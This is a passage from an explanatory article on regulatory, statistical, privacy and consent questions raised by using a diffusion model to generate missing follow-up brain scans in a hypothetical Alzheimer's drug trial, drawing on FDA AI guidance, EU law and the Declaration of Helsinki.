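**Step 4 is the plan.** For a high-risk model, the FDA may request everything on its list: the model's inputs, structure and training method, where the training data came from and why they were chosen, and tests on independent data. The training data should be relevant, which includes having enough people who represent the trial's participants. ADNI would be a weak choice because its volunteers did not receive the trial drug. The company would also have to describe how it measured the volumes used as the reference in its tests, and how accurate the method is.

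Most of the performance measures that the FDA lists, such as sensitivity and specificity, suit models that sort people into categories. For predicted volumes, the company would need to measure the average signed error at 18 months and check that its uncertainty ranges contain the real volume as often as they should. The FDA wants confidence intervals for all such estimates and suggests repeatability studies, which for a diffusion model would mean running it many times on the same person's data.

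The most important test is on people who took the drug and then stopped attending, because their scans are the ones missing. If individual prediction errors have an SD of 1.7 points, the company needs real 18-month scans from about 90 such people to rule out an average error of 0.36 points, even if the generator's average error is actually zero. It could look for these scans in an earlier trial of the same drug. Otherwise it would have to persuade 90 of the 150 missing participants to come back, which would supply most of the missing scans.

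In steps 5 and 6, the company carries out the plan and reports on it. The FDA encourages sponsors to discuss the plan first. The company should also fix the version of the generator, the number of runs and the random seeds (the numbers that determine which noise the program draws) before anyone knows who received the drug. Otherwise, it could generate the 240 scans repeatedly and keep the set with the best result. Its report would have to explain every departure from the plan, such as regenerating a scan because the segmentation program failed.

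**Step 7, the decision.** The FDA lists several options for when the evidence is too weak. The company could reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, or do more testing and add training data. It could control the risk, for example by limiting the number of generated scans. It could change the modelling approach, perhaps by using a standard method to impute volumes from the scans at months 6 and 12. Finally, the company or the FDA could reject this use of the model.

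The company would need much less evidence to use the same generator's predictions as a prognostic covariate. The generator would predict 18-month volumes for all 1,200 participants from their baseline scans, and the company would use these predictions only to adjust the analysis of the real volumes.

| | Replacing missing scans | Prognostic covariate |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | 240 outcomes | One baseline variable for each of 1,200 people |
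| Data it may use | Baseline and later visits | Baseline only |
| Model influence | Substantial | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Likely model risk | High | Medium |
| Most important evidence | Average signed error in people who dropped out, for each group | Correlation with real atrophy in independent data |
| Result of a poor model | False benefit, missed benefit or hidden harm | Little or no gain in precision |

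The consequence is high in both columns because the FDA defines it by the decision at stake, regardless of how the sponsor uses the model. The medium rating follows the example of Drug B, in which high consequence and low influence give medium risk. The covariate does not address the 240 missing scans, so the company would still need a separate method for those, with its own assumptions and sensitivity analysis.

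### When a generator becomes a medical device

The FDA's AI guidance does not address whether particular software counts as a medical device, but notes that this depends on the intended use. In American law, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The European definition also includes prediction and prognosis. A program that shows a doctor how a patient's brain is likely to look in five years would therefore probably count as a device in Europe if its developer sold it for that purpose.

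If statisticians use the same program to adjust a comparison between two groups after a trial has ended, it affects nobody's care and would probably not be a medical device. Some uses fall between these cases because they affect individual participants during a trial. For example, investigators might decide whether someone can continue taking an antibody using a generated scan, which cannot show new swelling or bleeding. Labelling the software "for research only" would not make that use safe.

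Device status also matters under the EU's AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Most uses of AI in developing medicines fall outside the high-risk requirements, according to *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The Act also requires providers of image generators to add a machine-readable mark showing that their output is artificial, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Many academic brain-scan generators would probably be exempt, so the Act may not require labels on the datasets where they would be most useful.

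### Whose data a generated scan is

European law does not define synthetic data, as Jiang, Domingues and Mendes (2025) explain in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is an EU framework for sharing health data across borders, including for research. Supporters hope synthetic images will make sharing easier by removing the link to real patients. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody could reasonably re-identify the person, and Jiang and colleagues describe the status of synthetic data under this rule as unclear.

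The privacy argument is weaker for follow-up scans than for images of invented people. A generated follow-up is designed to preserve one real person's anatomy, and in a trial it also carries that person's study number. Such a scan would be hard to defend as anonymous, and a research team sharing it would probably need the same safeguards as for the baseline scan.

The people whose data train a generator also have an interest in privacy. Jiang and colleagues describe a generator trained on photographs of the faces of adolescents with rare mutations. If its developers had released the trained model, attackers could have worked out whether a particular person's picture was in the training data. If a brain-scan generator were trained only on people with a rare dementia, the same attack could reveal a person's diagnosis. Adding noise during training reduces the risk but can also make the output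 less accurate, and small groups may be affected most.

### What participants should be told

Many people whose scans trained a generator never explicitly agreed to that use. Jiang and colleagues discuss broad consent, in which participants agree in advance to future research under continuing oversight, but note that it remains controversial for data that researchers turn into synthetic datasets. They also cite the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research ethics, which requires an ethics committee to approve any future use that researchers couldn't foresee when people gave consent.

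The FDA's AI guidance does not cover participant protection and refers sponsors to the agency's existing regulations. The joint EMA and FDA principles come closer to addressing this by calling for plain-language information, including for patients, about what an AI system does, how well it performs, what data it relies on and what its limits are.

In the invented trial, this would mean telling people before they enrol that the team may predict their final scan if they miss it, and that the prediction will count towards the result. The consent form should explain that a predicted scan cannot reveal bleeding, a stroke or a tumour, so missing the visit also means missing a safety check. It should also state whether the company will use participants' scans to train other models, and whether it can remove them later. Some participants may expect to stop contributing to the study when they leave,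 so the team should tell them in advance if it plans to generate data for them after that.

### Questions that no rule answers

No regulator has stated how large a generator's average error can be, or what share of a trial's outcomes a sponsor can generate. A single limit for all trials would make little sense, because an error of 0.36 points that overturns one trial's result may be harmless in another trial with a larger effect. Regulators could instead require sponsors to calculate each trial's tipping point, which ICH's rules already provide for, and to show that the generator's error is smaller.

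It is also unclear whether a trial's records should treat a generated scan as an image or as part of the statistical analysis. If it is an image, the sponsor might store it with the real scans, where a later user could mistake it for a real one. If it is part of the analysis, the sponsor would store the code, model version, inputs and random seeds that produced it. Treating it as analysis seems safer, because a reviewer could reproduce the scan or replace it with a different assumption.

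Consent forms can explain what happens when someone withdraws, but the rules do not settle what should happen. ICH says nobody can be kept in a trial against their will. Generating later scans from a person's baseline scan creates new data about them after they have left, even though they do not return to the clinic. Standard imputation does this too, but the concern is milder because it produces a number rather than a picture of the person's brain.

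The largest regulatory gap is in research datasets. The FDA's AI guidance applies only when a model's output supports a decision about a drug, so it wouldn't cover a team that replaced a cohort's missing scans with generated ones and published a rate of atrophy. Years later, a company might use that rate to decide how many people to enrol in a trial or to judge whether a treated group had declined unusually slowly. The guidance would then apply to the company's submission, but the company and the regulator might not know that the rate was based partly on generated scans.
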